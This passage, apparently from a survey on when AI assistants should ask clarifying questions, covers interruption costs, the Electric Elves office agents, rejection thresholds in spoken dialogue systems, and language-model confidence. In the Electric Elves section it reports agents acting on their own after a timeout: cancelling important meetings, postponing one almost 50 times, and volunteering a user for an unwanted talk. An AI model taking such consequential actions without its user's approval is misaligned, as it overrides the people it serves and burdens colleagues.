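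The two users took less than 15 minutes to set the prices and the groups of callers, and about two hours to label past meetings. At $30 an hour, the labelling would cost $60 of a user's time. If each question saved $0.60, 100 questions would recover that cost, though the labels also improved how the phone handled calls when it asked nothing.

### What interruptions do to people's work

The Microsoft prices are people's own estimates of what an interruption costs them, but experiments can measure some of its effects directly. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager answering a full inbox. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them by phone or instant message about every two minutes to ask a question. In one of these rounds the questions were about human resources,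 and in the other they were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to answer 12 emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors per email | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
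| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

Interrupted participants worked faster and made about as many errors, but felt more stress, frustration and time pressure. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. A designer who measured only lost working time would therefore underestimate the cost of an interruption. An advantage of measuring willingness to pay is that it can include stress as well as time, provided people can anticipate the stress when they name a price.

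Questions on the same topic as the work were no less disruptive. This suggests that an assistant's clarifying questions may be disruptive even though they concern the user's own task. But the supervisor's questions didn't help with the emails, whereas a good clarifying question improves the user's result. Participants who were more open to new experiences, or who had a greater need for structure, finished interrupted work sooner. These two traits explained about 14% of the variation in time.

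The finding on speed may not hold generally. Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress*, reports nearly the opposite, that interruptions lengthened tasks but did not affect stress. If interruptions can either shorten or lengthen tasks, a designer should not apply a figure for lost time from one kind of work to another.

Some estimates for programmers are much higher than those in the Microsoft examples. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research that puts recovery from an on-screen interruption at 10 to 15 minutes for someone fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture or security. At $60 an hour, each interruption would cost $10 to $60, compared with $1 for the busy BusyBody user. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) describes a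 wearable-sensor study in which interruptions were associated with more stress during code writing than during other programming tasks.

The gap between $1 and $60 is less surprising given that the BusyBody price was for an alert, which the user can glance at and ignore. A clarifying question needs an answer, and the price of an alert doesn't include the effort of answering.

The interruption cost should include only the disruption that a question adds, because users may be interrupted even when the assistant asks nothing. Mark told Gallup that people are as likely to interrupt themselves as to be interrupted by others. Research on 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, also cited in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, found that self-interruptions can be more disruptive than interruptions by others.

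### Interruptions by AI assistants

Recent studies have looked at interruptions by AI assistants. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) gave 18 programmers three versions of a coding assistant. One responded only to prompts, while the others also acted without being prompted, for example when the programmer ran the code or finished a block. Across 398 such interventions, participants used the assistant in 53% and ignored or did not notice it in 35%. The remaining 12% were disruptions, in which the programmer stopped to look at what the assistant had done, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it.

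On a seven-point scale, participants rated the disruption at 1.6 for the version that waited for prompts, and at 3.8 and 4.6 for the other two. The three versions did not differ significantly in how long the tasks took, so measuring time alone would not have revealed the disruption, as in the email experiment.

In the same study, the assistant stepped in after a period of inactivity, which is a popular way of guessing when a user is free. The designers assumed that an idle programmer has a low mental workload, but participants said they were often thinking hard at those moments. Horvitz and Apacible had also found activity and inactivity to be useful evidence, but their models learned what inactivity meant for each person from that person's own labels. An assistant without those labels has to guess, and may mistake concentration for free time.

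Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional developers doing their normal work over five days. Their assistant offered help on three occasions:

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Accepted | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an ambiguous prompt | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |
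| After the developer committed (saved) a finished change | 155 | 52% | not given |

The remaining offers after ambiguous prompts got no response. Of the three, ambiguous prompts are the closest to a case for a clarifying question, but the assistant offered suggestions there as well as guidance, so the 46% is only a rough guide to how developers would receive a question. The offers after a declined edit, which one developer said felt "like advertisement", show that a sign of an unmet need is not always a good moment to interrupt.

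In interviews for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 11 of 12 daily users of agents said they switched to another work task while waiting for an agent, and some lost their concentration as a result. The paper raises the possibility that interrupting users during such waits might disrupt them less, but the interviews suggest that a question from the agent may reach someone who is busy with something else. In a second study, 16 people used a side panel that showed the agent's unstated decisions while it worked. They felt less distracted and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but their mental workload went up.

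Quieter forms of communication seem to help, as the Notification Platform's prices would suggest. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 30 people answer arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet in the background. A small window changed color when the agent ran into trouble, and a summary brought the user up to date when they returned to the spreadsheet. With this design, participants did better on the two tasks combined than with text updates, and the signals did not disrupt the arithmetic. None of these studies put a price on the interruptions, so a designer can use them to rank ways and times of asking but not to set a threshold.

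### Objections to willingness to pay

Participants in the Microsoft studies didn't pay anything, and they might have named different figures if they had. What people say they want can also differ from what they accept when they have to deal with a real interruption. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. In Kuo and colleagues' work, developers accepted 46% of the offers they received after an ambiguous prompt. The two figures come from different people and different kinds of interruption, so the gap between them proves little.

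A user who overstates every price by the same factor gets the same decisions, since only the ratios matter. An error in the interruption prices alone can change the decisions. In the earlier example, doubling only the interruption prices would make a ringing phone cost $12 in the meeting and $2 outside it, and the question would cost $2 instead of $1. Knowing whether the user will attend would then save only $0.80, less than the question's price, so the program would stop asking. This is a danger when the user imagines the price of an interruption but the error cost is an actual sum, such as an airline's change fee.

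Researchers can also observe real payments. In *Do Interruptions Pay Off?*, Acquisti and Spiekermann (2011) used advertisements to interrupt people who were testing a computer game, and found that the interruptions lowered what they would pay for a product carrying the advertised brand. The experiment measured the harm to the advertiser, not what people would pay to avoid interruptions, so it does not check the Microsoft prices. A closer test for an assistant would offer users a small sum for each question they agree to answer, and record the price at which they accept.

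The amount people would pay to avoid a question also depends on their income. A well-paid manager may offer $5 to avoid a question, while a student who is just as bothered by it would offer $0.50. This matters less for an assistant that serves one person, because it compares amounts that the same person would pay. The manager would pay more than the student to avoid a question, but also more to avoid spending an hour correcting a mistake. When a mistake would instead lose a fixed amount, such as the price of a $500 ticket, that loss is smaller relative to the value of the manager's time, so the assistant is right to ask the manager less often.

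The reply fails when an interruption burdens one person and benefits another. If a company's assistant used dollar prices to choose which of two employees to interrupt with a question, it would always pick the lower-paid one, even if both minded equally. Bayesphone has a milder version of the problem, because the person receiving the calls sets the price of deferring them, so a caller's urgent need counts only as much as that person thinks it should. To treat people's time equally, a designer could measure both burdens in minutes or rated effort instead.

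People may also misjudge their own attention, or set a price on a calm day that is wrong for a stressful one. A participant in Kapoor and Horvitz's study noticed that the pop-up questions were more annoying when other things were already causing stress, which the program could not detect. Setting separate prices for a few states of busyness helps only to the extent that the program can tell those states apart.

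In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measure the attention each question takes without asking anyone to put a price on it. They assign each question between one and three units of attention, and add more if it is hard to read or if the agent could have found the answer elsewhere. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, the measure matched human raters' judgments of which took more effort 75% of the time. Because users value a unit of attention differently, the researchers calculate the value at which a user would be indifferent between two ways of asking.

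In their customer-service tasks with simulated users, for example, agents that could ask unlimited questions averaged 49.4 out of 100 on the tasks and 29.5 out of 100 on attention cost. Agents limited to one to three questions averaged 44.7 and 13.7. The limit lowers task success by 4.7 points and attention cost by 15.8 points, so it suits any user who would give up more than about 0.3 points of success to reduce attention cost by one point. A designer still has to judge whether a user is above or below that threshold, but this is easier than setting an exact value on the user's attention.

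## Electric Elves and the unanswered question

An unanswered question from Bayesphone did little harm, because the meeting had not started. Silence does more harm when other people are waiting for the answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran into this problem with Electric Elves, a team of office assistants they built and used themselves.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes an attempt to solve this problem. An assistant with adjustable autonomy varies how much it decides for itself and hands some decisions to a person. Ten members of a research group used the system heavily from June to December 2000. Each had an assistant called Friday, and five to ten Fridays usually ran at a time, day and night. A Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was late, volunteered the user for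 research talks, ordered lunch and posted the user's location on a web page. It asked the user questions through a dialog box on a workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm VII handheld computer, which could carry a GPS receiver.

Friday's most frequent and hardest decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. Like LookOut, Friday had to infer what its user intended without a request to interpret. The user generally knew the answer but might not see Friday's question. A wrong guess could cancel a meeting that everyone wanted, while a long wait for a reply left the other attendees sitting in the meeting room.

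### Decision trees and a five-minute timeout

The first version of Friday learned from its user when to ask. Each time a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation. It then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning program, turned the answers into two decision trees (sets of branching rules). One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether Friday should take that action or ask. CAP, an earlier meeting scheduler, had used the same kind of learning successfully.

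Neither tree had a rule for how long to wait for a reply. When Friday followed the second tree and asked the user, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues who had turned up for the meeting wasted their time. The researchers therefore added a timeout, so that Friday took the action itself if the user had not replied within five minutes.

This worked better, but once the system was running around the clock it made some dramatic mistakes. Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples. David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to decide alone. Another Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give, after it timed out again and generalized from too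 few examples.

If the user didn't reply within five minutes, the timeout gave the decision back to the assistant, which had asked because it handled such cases poorly and was no better at them after the wait. Five minutes was also far too short for some questions. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to reply at a workstation, an hour on a Palm handheld, and about two days when the question was about giving a talk. If a user is equally likely to reply at any moment, as their model assumes, about 63% of users at a workstation would answer within five minutes. Only 8% would on a handheld, and about one in 600 would when the question was about a talk, so the assistant would almost always make that decision itself.

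The 50 postponements, by contrast, came from Friday correctly applying a rule it had learned. Each delay was small, but the rule did not factor in the nuisance to everyone else. The trees recorded which action a user preferred but not how much worse the alternatives were. With enough examples they might have learned to avoid serious mistakes, but Scerri and colleagues expected this to take a very large amount of training data.

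### Asking, buying time and acting

In their replacement, Friday chooses a strategy before it asks, including what to do if the user doesn't reply. A strategy is a sequence of steps that ends as soon as someone makes the decision. Friday can ask the user and wait for a set time, make the decision itself, or change the schedule so that the decision can wait. One strategy is to ask, wait five minutes and then act, which is what the timeout did. Another is to ask, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user doesn't reply, keep waiting, and act only if there is still no reply.

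To compare strategies, the model needs the chance that the user has answered by any given time, the quality of the user's decision and of Friday's, the cost of waiting, and the cost and effect of a change to the schedule. Quality here means expected utility, so it already includes the error cost. If Friday asks at time 0 and acts alone at time T, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] · [Q_Friday(T) − W(T)]

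P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, F(T) is the chance that the user has replied by T, and W(t) is the total cost of having waited until t. The first part covers cases where the user answers in time. The second covers cases where Friday has to decide after everyone has incurred the cost of waiting. Setting T to zero gives the value of acting at once, and letting T grow without limit gives the value of waiting indefinitely.

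Postponing the meeting adds a fixed cost and moves the waiting cost back to an earlier point on its curve. If Friday postpones by 15 minutes just as the meeting is due to begin, the next minute of waiting for a reply adds only as much cost as a minute of waiting 15 minutes before a meeting, when nobody is in the room yet.

### When to stop waiting

Friday should keep waiting as long as the next minute is worth more than it costs. Differentiating the formula, with the two qualities held constant, gives the condition for waiting a little longer:

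r · (Q_user − Q_Friday) > w

Here r is the rate at which the user replies, given that they haven't answered yet, and w is the rate at which the waiting cost rises. The cost of the minutes already spent waiting does not appear, because Friday can't recover it.

The following numbers are invented. A meeting is about to start and the user isn't there. The user's decision would be worth $30 to the group, and Friday's own guess would be worth only $10 because it is sometimes wrong. Keeping the attendees waiting for t minutes costs $0.20 × t², which is $5 after five minutes and $20 after ten. A user at a workstation takes five minutes to reply on average, so r is 0.2 per minute, and another minute of waiting is worth about 0.2 × ($30 − $10) = $4. The cost of waiting rises by $0.40t per minute, which reaches $4 at ten minutes, so Friday should act then.

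In this example, acting at once is worth $10, asking with a five-minute timeout is worth $20, and asking with a ten-minute timeout is worth $21.35. If the user is on a handheld and takes an hour to reply on average, the five-minute timeout is worth only $6.87, which is less than acting at once. Friday's best timeout is then 50 seconds, which is worth just 14 cents more than acting at once, so Friday should not ask if the question costs the user even $1 of attention.

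The table adds the option of postponing the meeting by 15 minutes and then asking. Postponing costs $5, and waiting is free until the new start time.

| User's average time to reply | Best time to stop waiting | Value of asking, then acting | Value of postponing, asking, then acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50 minutes | **$29.60** | $25.00 |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | $21.35 | **$24.57** |
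| 20 minutes | 2.5 minutes | $11.20 | **$16.12** |
| 1 hour | 50 seconds | **$10.14** | $9.53 |

Giving the user 15 more minutes to reply is worthwhile only in the middle rows, because a fast user will reply soon anyway and a slow one probably won't reply even with the extra time. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their version of the model, in which waiting costs rise exponentially.

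The second column gives the fastest users the most time because of the assumption that a silent user is as likely to reply in the next minute as in the first. Scerri and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation for people who move around a building. But someone who normally answers within a minute and has been silent for ten has probably left the desk, so r should fall as the silence continues, and Friday should stop waiting much sooner than the table shows.

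A finite timeout also requires the waiting cost to accelerate or the chance of a reply to fall. If the waiting cost rises by the same amount each minute and r stays constant, neither side of the condition changes. Then if the first minute of waiting is worthwhile, so is every later one, and Friday should leave the decision with the user however long that takes. This could suit a question that delays only the user's own work, but not one that keeps a room full of people waiting.

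### From the model to a working assistant

Friday had to apply the model while the user's location and the time left before the meeting kept changing. The researchers used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. For each meeting, the process included about 2,800 possible situations, defined by such things as the time until the meeting, the user's location and whether the user had replied, and it was used to compute the best action in each. In one plan, Friday asks the user, waits, and postpones the meeting by 15 minutes if there is still no answer.

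The designers set the penalties and rewards. Friday lost points for rescheduling a meeting, for making attendees wait and for contacting the user. It lost more for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog box on a workstation. It gained points if the meeting took place, and more if the user was there. The penalty for postponing a meeting depended on the number of attendees and the length of the delay. A fourth postponement had an infinite penalty, which alone would have prevented the series of almost 50 postponements.

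In the model, the best strategy depended on the user's location. For a small meeting in which the user had an active part, asking and then acting scored 41.9 if the user was in the office, compared with 14.8 for acting alone. If the user was away from the department, the score for asking fell to 31.4. For a large meeting in which an absent user would only have listened, asking scored 14.6, no better than acting alone. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the best of these cases and about −60 million for a small meeting with the user away. These figures overstate the harm of delaying a meeting because the model's waiting costs grow exponentially, but slower growth would probably still leave indefinite waiting with the lowest score.

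When the researchers varied the costs, Friday planned to ask most often when they were moderate. If the cost of rescheduling was low, Friday could safely reschedule without asking, and if it was very high, Friday could safely leave the meeting alone. When the cost of keeping people waiting was low, a mistake did little harm, so Friday had less need to ask. When that cost was high, Friday acted alone despite its poor judgment, because a question might go unanswered. Raising the stakes favored asking in the flight example, but it doesn't always do so here, because it also increases the harm from an unanswered question.

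Users could override the calculation with their own rules. Some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to consult them whenever they were in their office at the time of a meeting, because they knew they would always answer. The users wrote ten different rules in total, which cut the average number of actions Friday could take in a situation from 3.3 to 2.5. LookOut's users could adjust a threshold, but rules like these also let users tell the assistant things it can't easily learn, such as when they are sure to reply.

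A simpler method worked for choosing speakers. The system held an auction for each research talk, in which each user's Friday agent could bid for them. An auctioneer agent had to decide when to stop waiting for more bids or for the group's leader to choose. The costs hardly changed from one talk to the next, so one strategy was always best. The researchers replaced the general planner with three lines of code that waited for the leader and then acted. On records of three past auctions, the planner closed with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the short program with 26%, 20% and 23%. A fixed timeout can therefore work well if the designer calculates it for one kind of decision and uses it only for that kind.

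### Seven months of use

Over the seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed (counting cancellations for travel as delays), and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without asking. The auctions filled seven speaking slots, five of them without a human decision. Group members sent very few emails saying they would be late, and they often ordered lunch through Friday.

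After the new method replaced the decision trees, none of the four dramatic mistakes happened again. Scerri and colleagues report that the remaining errors were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. They also say that small changes to the costs they had chosen had little effect on the policy, so the costs did not have to be exact.

This is more evidence from real use than LookOut or Bayesphone provided, but it has gaps. Scerri and colleagues don't report how many decisions the first version made, so it is hard to know how often its mistakes should have recurred by chance. The new version counted the cost of errors, planned ahead, limited postponements and adapted its waiting time, but no experiment separated the effects of these changes. No one measured how many of Friday's decisions were right or how much time they saved. The users were the researchers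 and their own group, who may have been more patient with the system than other office workers would be.

Despite the GPS receivers and other sensors, Friday was often uncertain where its users were, and even a correct location was only a rough guide to whether someone was on their way. Some users began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. They were spending their own time to prevent Friday's possible mistakes, and the model did not count that time. Users also lost some privacy to the tracking, because their locations were always on the web. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later article on the project, lists privacy, social norms in the office and adjustable autonomy among the subjects the researchers learned about from it.

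The model also treats each question in isolation. A user who receives six questions at once will probably answer each more slowly, so each additional question lowers the value of the others. When several attendees are late, their Fridays may all interrupt them about a meeting that one of the Fridays is about to postpone anyway. Scerri and colleagues left both problems for future work.

Timing a question also involves a compromise. If Friday asks long before the meeting, a slow reply does little harm, but the user may not yet know whether they will be late. The planner could therefore delay a question. In four of the six situations for which Scerri and colleagues list the chosen strategy, the planner postponed the meeting twice before asking the user, to give the uncertainty time to clear. This spared the user an early question but disrupted everyone else's schedule. It was the right choice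 only if the designers had set the cost of a postponement correctly, and they had not measured that cost for the other attendees.

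## Spoken dialogue systems and the cost of a misheard request

The designers of Electric Elves chose Friday's costs by judgment. Designers of telephone systems could estimate costs from calls, because each call succeeds or fails and a recording shows what went wrong. In *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) estimated the costs of different mistakes from their effect on the success of calls, then used those costs to set rejection thresholds. They applied the method to RoomLine, an automated service for reserving conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. The full data are in Bohus's doctoral thesis, *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (2007).

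When a caller speaks, a speech recognizer produces its best guess at the words and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system then has four options. It can accept the guess, confirm it explicitly ("Did you say Thursday?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning Thursday in its next question so that the caller can object, or reject the utterance and ask the caller to try again. In a typical system, three thresholds on the confidence score separate these options, much as two thresholds separated LookOut's three options.

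A spoken dialogue system can accept a request it misheard or reject one it understood correctly. In one of Bohus's examples, a caller asks for a room "next Thursday", which the recognizer turns into "next Tuesday" with a confidence of 0.68. The system accepts the date, and the caller may not notice the error until it lists the rooms free on Tuesday. Another caller asks for a room that holds forty people and has a network connection and a projector. The system extracts all three requirements correctly but rejects the utterance because its confidence score is only 0.14. In 226 calls that Bohus examined, about 40% of rejections discarded something the system had understood correctly.

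Designers mostly set the rejection threshold by rules of thumb. The Nuance speech recognizer had a default of 45 out of 100, and its manual strongly advised against changing the default. Some designers assumed that a misreading cost as much as a false rejection. Others assumed it cost twice as much, since the caller would need at least one more turn to correct it. Researchers had already begun to measure these costs. Hirschman and Pao's *The cost of errors in a spoken language system* (1993) studied how much miscommunication hindered people in solving a problem, and *Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System* (2001) fitted error costs to data from that system.

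### Costs from successful and failed calls

Bohus begins with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each call supplies one data point, and the model is

ln [P(success) / P(failure)] = α − β · (share of turns misread) − γ · (share of turns not understood)

The left side of the equation is the log odds of success. A turn counts as not understood if the system got nothing usable from it or rejected it. Fitting the model to recorded calls gives β and γ, the costs of the two kinds of error in units of log odds, so nobody has to set them by hand.

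Bohus fitted the model to 411 RoomLine calls and to 432 calls to Let's Go!, which gave bus times to the public in Pittsburgh. The last three rows below were calculated from the fitted equations.

| | RoomLine | Let's Go! |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that succeeded | 81% | 56% |
| Cost of misreadings (β) | 11.28 | 9.29 |
| Cost of turns not understood (γ) | 4.36 | 8.17 |
| Predicted success if each error affects 10% of turns | 90% | 93% |
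| The same, with misreadings at 20% | 75% | 84% |
| The same, with turns not understood at 20% | 86% | 86% |

A misreading was 2.6 times as costly as a failure to understand in RoomLine, but only 1.1 times as costly in Let's Go!. Bohus suggests this is because Let's Go! explicitly confirmed every piece of information, so callers could correct a misreading at once. RoomLine often moved on without asking, and corrections were harder later in the call. The rule of thumb that misreadings cost twice as much would have been wrong for both systems.

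The comparison also shows a problem with the method. The cost of an error includes the cost of repairing it, which depends on how soon the caller learns of the error, and therefore on how often the system confirms. A designer who uses the fitted costs to justify fewer confirmations will raise the cost of misreadings and have to fit the costs again.

### A threshold for each kind of question

Mishearing the answer to "How may I help you?" may matter less than mishearing a start time, so Bohus estimated separate costs for different points in the call. The data came from a study in which 46 people each tried to make up to ten reservations with given requirements. Their 449 calls contained 8,278 caller turns, all recorded with a rejection threshold of 0.3. A transcriber wrote down what the callers said. A program then compared each turn's transcript with the system's interpretation and counted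 the correct and incorrect items of information, such as a date or a room size.

RoomLine had 71 dialogue states. With two counts for each state, the regression would have needed 142 variables, far too many for 449 calls. Bohus therefore sorted the states by hand into three groups.

| Kind of question | Benefit of correct items (u) | Cost of incorrect items (k) | Standard error of k | Best rejection threshold |
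|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("How may I help you?") | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Yes or no | 3.39 | 0.62 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Other, such as the start time | 2.53 | 3.56 | 1.12 | 0.61 |

The benefit u is how much the log odds of success rise when the average number of correct items per turn goes up by one, and k is how much they fall when the average number of incorrect items per turn goes up by one. False rejections need no separate cost, because a system that rejects a correct item already loses u.

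Bohus calculated which utterances RoomLine would have accepted at each possible threshold, and chose the threshold with the highest value of u times the correct items minus k times the incorrect ones. For questions such as the start time, a threshold of 0.3 let through 0.72 correct and 0.25 incorrect items per turn, for a value of 2.53 × 0.72 − 3.56 × 0.25 = 0.93. A threshold of 0.61 let through 0.66 correct and 0.17 incorrect items, for a value of 1.06. The higher threshold has the higher value because it rejects slightly more incorrect items than correct ones, and each incorrect item lowers the value by more than a correct item raises it.

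The rule for two interpretations gives a rough check on these results. If an utterance contains one item, which is right with probability p, the system should accept it when p·u > (1 − p)·k, or p > k/(k + u). The thresholds for the three kinds of question are then 0.39, 0.15 and 0.58, the last of which is close to the 0.61 that Bohus found. For yes-or-no questions, any threshold between 0 and 0.6 worked about equally well, since the recognizer nearly always gave a "yes" or a "no" a high confidence score.

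For open questions, the best threshold was clearly 0 rather than 0.39, because the confidence scores were badly calibrated. Bohus had trained the scoring model on earlier calls in which long utterances were often requests that RoomLine couldn't handle, so it gave long utterances low scores. Participants in the study also gave long answers to the open question, but RoomLine could usually handle them. As a result, RoomLine falsely rejected 17.4% of utterances at that point in the call, compared with about 2% elsewhere. Choosing the threshold from recorded results corrected for the faulty scores, whereas computing it from costs alone would not have.

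The model predicts that the new thresholds would raise the success rate from 82.75% to 87.16%. Bohus notes that only another experiment could confirm this, because different thresholds change how the conversation goes, but he does not report one. The prediction also depends on some imprecise estimates. The standard errors for the first two kinds of question are larger than the costs themselves, so the data are consistent with wrong answers to those questions doing no harm. If the estimated cost for yes-or-no questions is right, a designer would need about 8,000 calls to distinguish it reliably from zero. The cost for questions such as the start time is estimated much more precisely. Bohus also fitted the model separately to each half of the data and got the same thresholds.

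As Bohus acknowledges, these regressions show correlation, not cause. A bad telephone line might both produce misreadings and make callers give up. Bohus partly checked for this by adding the recognizer's word error rate to the first model, which did not improve the predictions. In a further regression, on the length of successful calls, incorrect answers to open and yes-or-no questions went with slightly shorter calls. Mishearing people is unlikely to save time, so this result is another reason for caution. A wrong answer may move the call forward more than no answer would, and the regression leaves out failed calls.

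The fitted thresholds determine only whether RoomLine accepts or rejects an utterance, not whether it confirms one. Bohus proposes extending the method by counting how often a system accepts, rejects, explicitly confirms and implicitly confirms correct and incorrect items, which makes eight costs to estimate even before dividing the call into states. The costs of the two kinds of confirmation probably differ. According to *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs*, people who discovered an error through an implicit confirmation were less likely to recover from it, and took longer to do so, than people who discovered it in other ways, such as when the system rejected what they said.

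### Costs chosen by the designer

A designer who has no recorded calls can choose the costs directly. Horvitz and Paek did this in *Harnessing Models of Users' Goals to Mediate Clarification Dialog* (2001) for DeepListener, a program that interpreted spoken replies to LookOut's offers of help. DeepListener distinguished five situations: the user says yes, says no, is still thinking, makes an unrecognizable sound or says nothing. It could take five actions, including carrying out the service and asking the user to repeat the reply. The designers gave each of the 25 combinations a utility, which users or developers could change with sliders. After every reply, DeepListener chose the action with the highest expected utility.

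DeepListener also combined evidence from successive replies. In one session, a user sitting about four feet from a laptop in a noisy room said "okay", which the recognizer picked up with low confidence. DeepListener asked again, and the user said "yes". The confidence was low again, but the two replies together were enough for the system to go ahead. Suppose that the user wants the service with probability 0.6, and that each low-confidence yes is three times as likely from a user who wants it as from one who doesn't. The probability rises to 0.82 after one reply and 0.93 after two. A system with a threshold of 0.9 that judged each reply separately would keep asking.

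Horvitz and Paek also designed DeepListener on the assumption that a user's frustration grows with each turn. When the conversation was going badly enough, the system stopped repeating the question and explained the problem, for example by suggesting that the user adjust the microphone. Horvitz and Paek describe sample sessions but had not yet tested whether DeepListener did better than a simple command system.

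Apart from its allowance for frustration, DeepListener considered only the next action. Other researchers planned the whole conversation with a partially observable Markov decision process. This model extends the planning method Friday used to cases where the system can't observe something important, here what the caller wants. The designer assigns a reward to a right action and penalties to a wrong action and to each question. The planner finds the policy with the highest expected total reward.

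An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rewards. A caller wants either to keep a reservation or to cancel it, and the system starts by treating the two as equally likely. It can ask any number of times, and the recognizer gets each answer right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The system loses 1 point for each question and earns 5 for the right action. The best policy is to keep asking until one interpretation is ahead by a certain number of answers.

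| Penalty for the wrong action | Lead needed before acting | Average number of questions | Chance of the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 answer | 1.0 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 answers | 2.9 | 5.9% |
| 95 | 3 answers | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The penalty for asking a question matters just as much. When a wrong action is penalized 20 points, raising the penalty for a question from 1 point to 2 cuts the average number of questions from 2.9 to 1 and raises the chance of a wrong action from 5.9% to 20%. A designer who has measured neither penalty could easily choose 1 point or 2 for a question, and callers would have very different experiences depending on the choice.

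The example also shows the benefit of planning. After one answer, the leading interpretation has a probability of 0.8. A second answer raises this to 0.94 if it agrees and returns it to 0.5 if it disagrees. Averaged over both cases, the chance of a wrong action is still 20%, so a system that looks only one question ahead calculates no benefit from asking again, however large the penalty. A planner also considers that it can ask a third question if the second answer disagrees. With a penalty of 20, it therefore asks the second question, and its expected total is about 1.6 points higher.

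Planning was hard to apply to full-sized systems. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, recalls that early work confirmed the benefits of planning on "toy" systems but had trouble applying it straightforwardly. Bohus similarly criticizes systems that learn their policy by trial and error for needing much more data as the number of states and actions grows. NJFun, one such system, learned from practice conversations, with a reward based on whether the user completed the task. Its designers did not have to choose a penalty for each mistake, but the system chose between only two actions in each state.

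### What task success leaves out

In Bohus's main analysis, a caller who books the right room after answering the same question four times counts as a complete success. The annoyance affects the estimated costs only if it makes some callers give up. The second analysis, of call length, measures the extra time but not the frustration. In the email experiment by Mark and colleagues, interruptions raised stress without adding working time. Bohus says a designer could use satisfaction ratings as the outcome, but expects this to require more data because ratings also depend on each user's expectations.

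Task success also treats all failures alike. If RoomLine books the wrong day and the caller's colleagues find the room occupied, the regression counts one failed call, just as it would if the caller had hung up after a minute. This matters little in a study with imaginary meetings. But for an assistant that can delete files or spend money, most of the error cost may arise after the conversation ends, and the designer has to add it separately.

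RoomLine's technology is long out of date, but designers still have to set thresholds. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Murić and Minton (2026) optimize two thresholds for a program that sorts cases. The program accepts or rejects the clear cases automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. This resembles Bohus's search for the best rejection threshold, though here the question goes to a reviewer rather than the person who made the request.

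Estimating costs from the logs of a language-model assistant would be harder than it was for RoomLine. The participants in Bohus's study had written instructions, so it was easy to tell whether each call had succeeded. An assistant's users bring very different tasks, and a user who leaves without comment may be satisfied or may have given up. The logs would also be misleading if the assistant asked mainly about difficult requests, because those conversations would fail more often anyway and a regression could wrongly attribute the extra failures to the questions. A designer could avoid this by having the assistant choose at random whether to ask when the estimated costs of asking and acting are nearly equal. Neither choice would be much worse by those estimates, so the experiment would do users little harm, and the difference in outcomes would show the effect of asking.

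## Confidence thresholds and value of information in language-model agents

A language model's answer doesn't come with a confidence score like the one RoomLine's speech recognizer gave every utterance, so an agent built on such a model needs another way to estimate how confident to be in its interpretation before it can apply any rule for when to ask the user. Many of the rules researchers have tried on these agents leave out the stakes. Dong and colleagues built an agent whose rule includes them and compared it with several others.

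### Where the belief comes from

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask how confident it is. Other methods are to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or to read the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in two guessing games. After each clue, the model guessed the secret object or city, and the researchers measured its confidence in the guess. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy at the same stage of the game for Llama 3.1 70B.

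| Source of the confidence | Gap, guessing objects | Gap, guessing cities |
|---|---|---|
| The model states a number from 0 to 100 | 60 | 66 |
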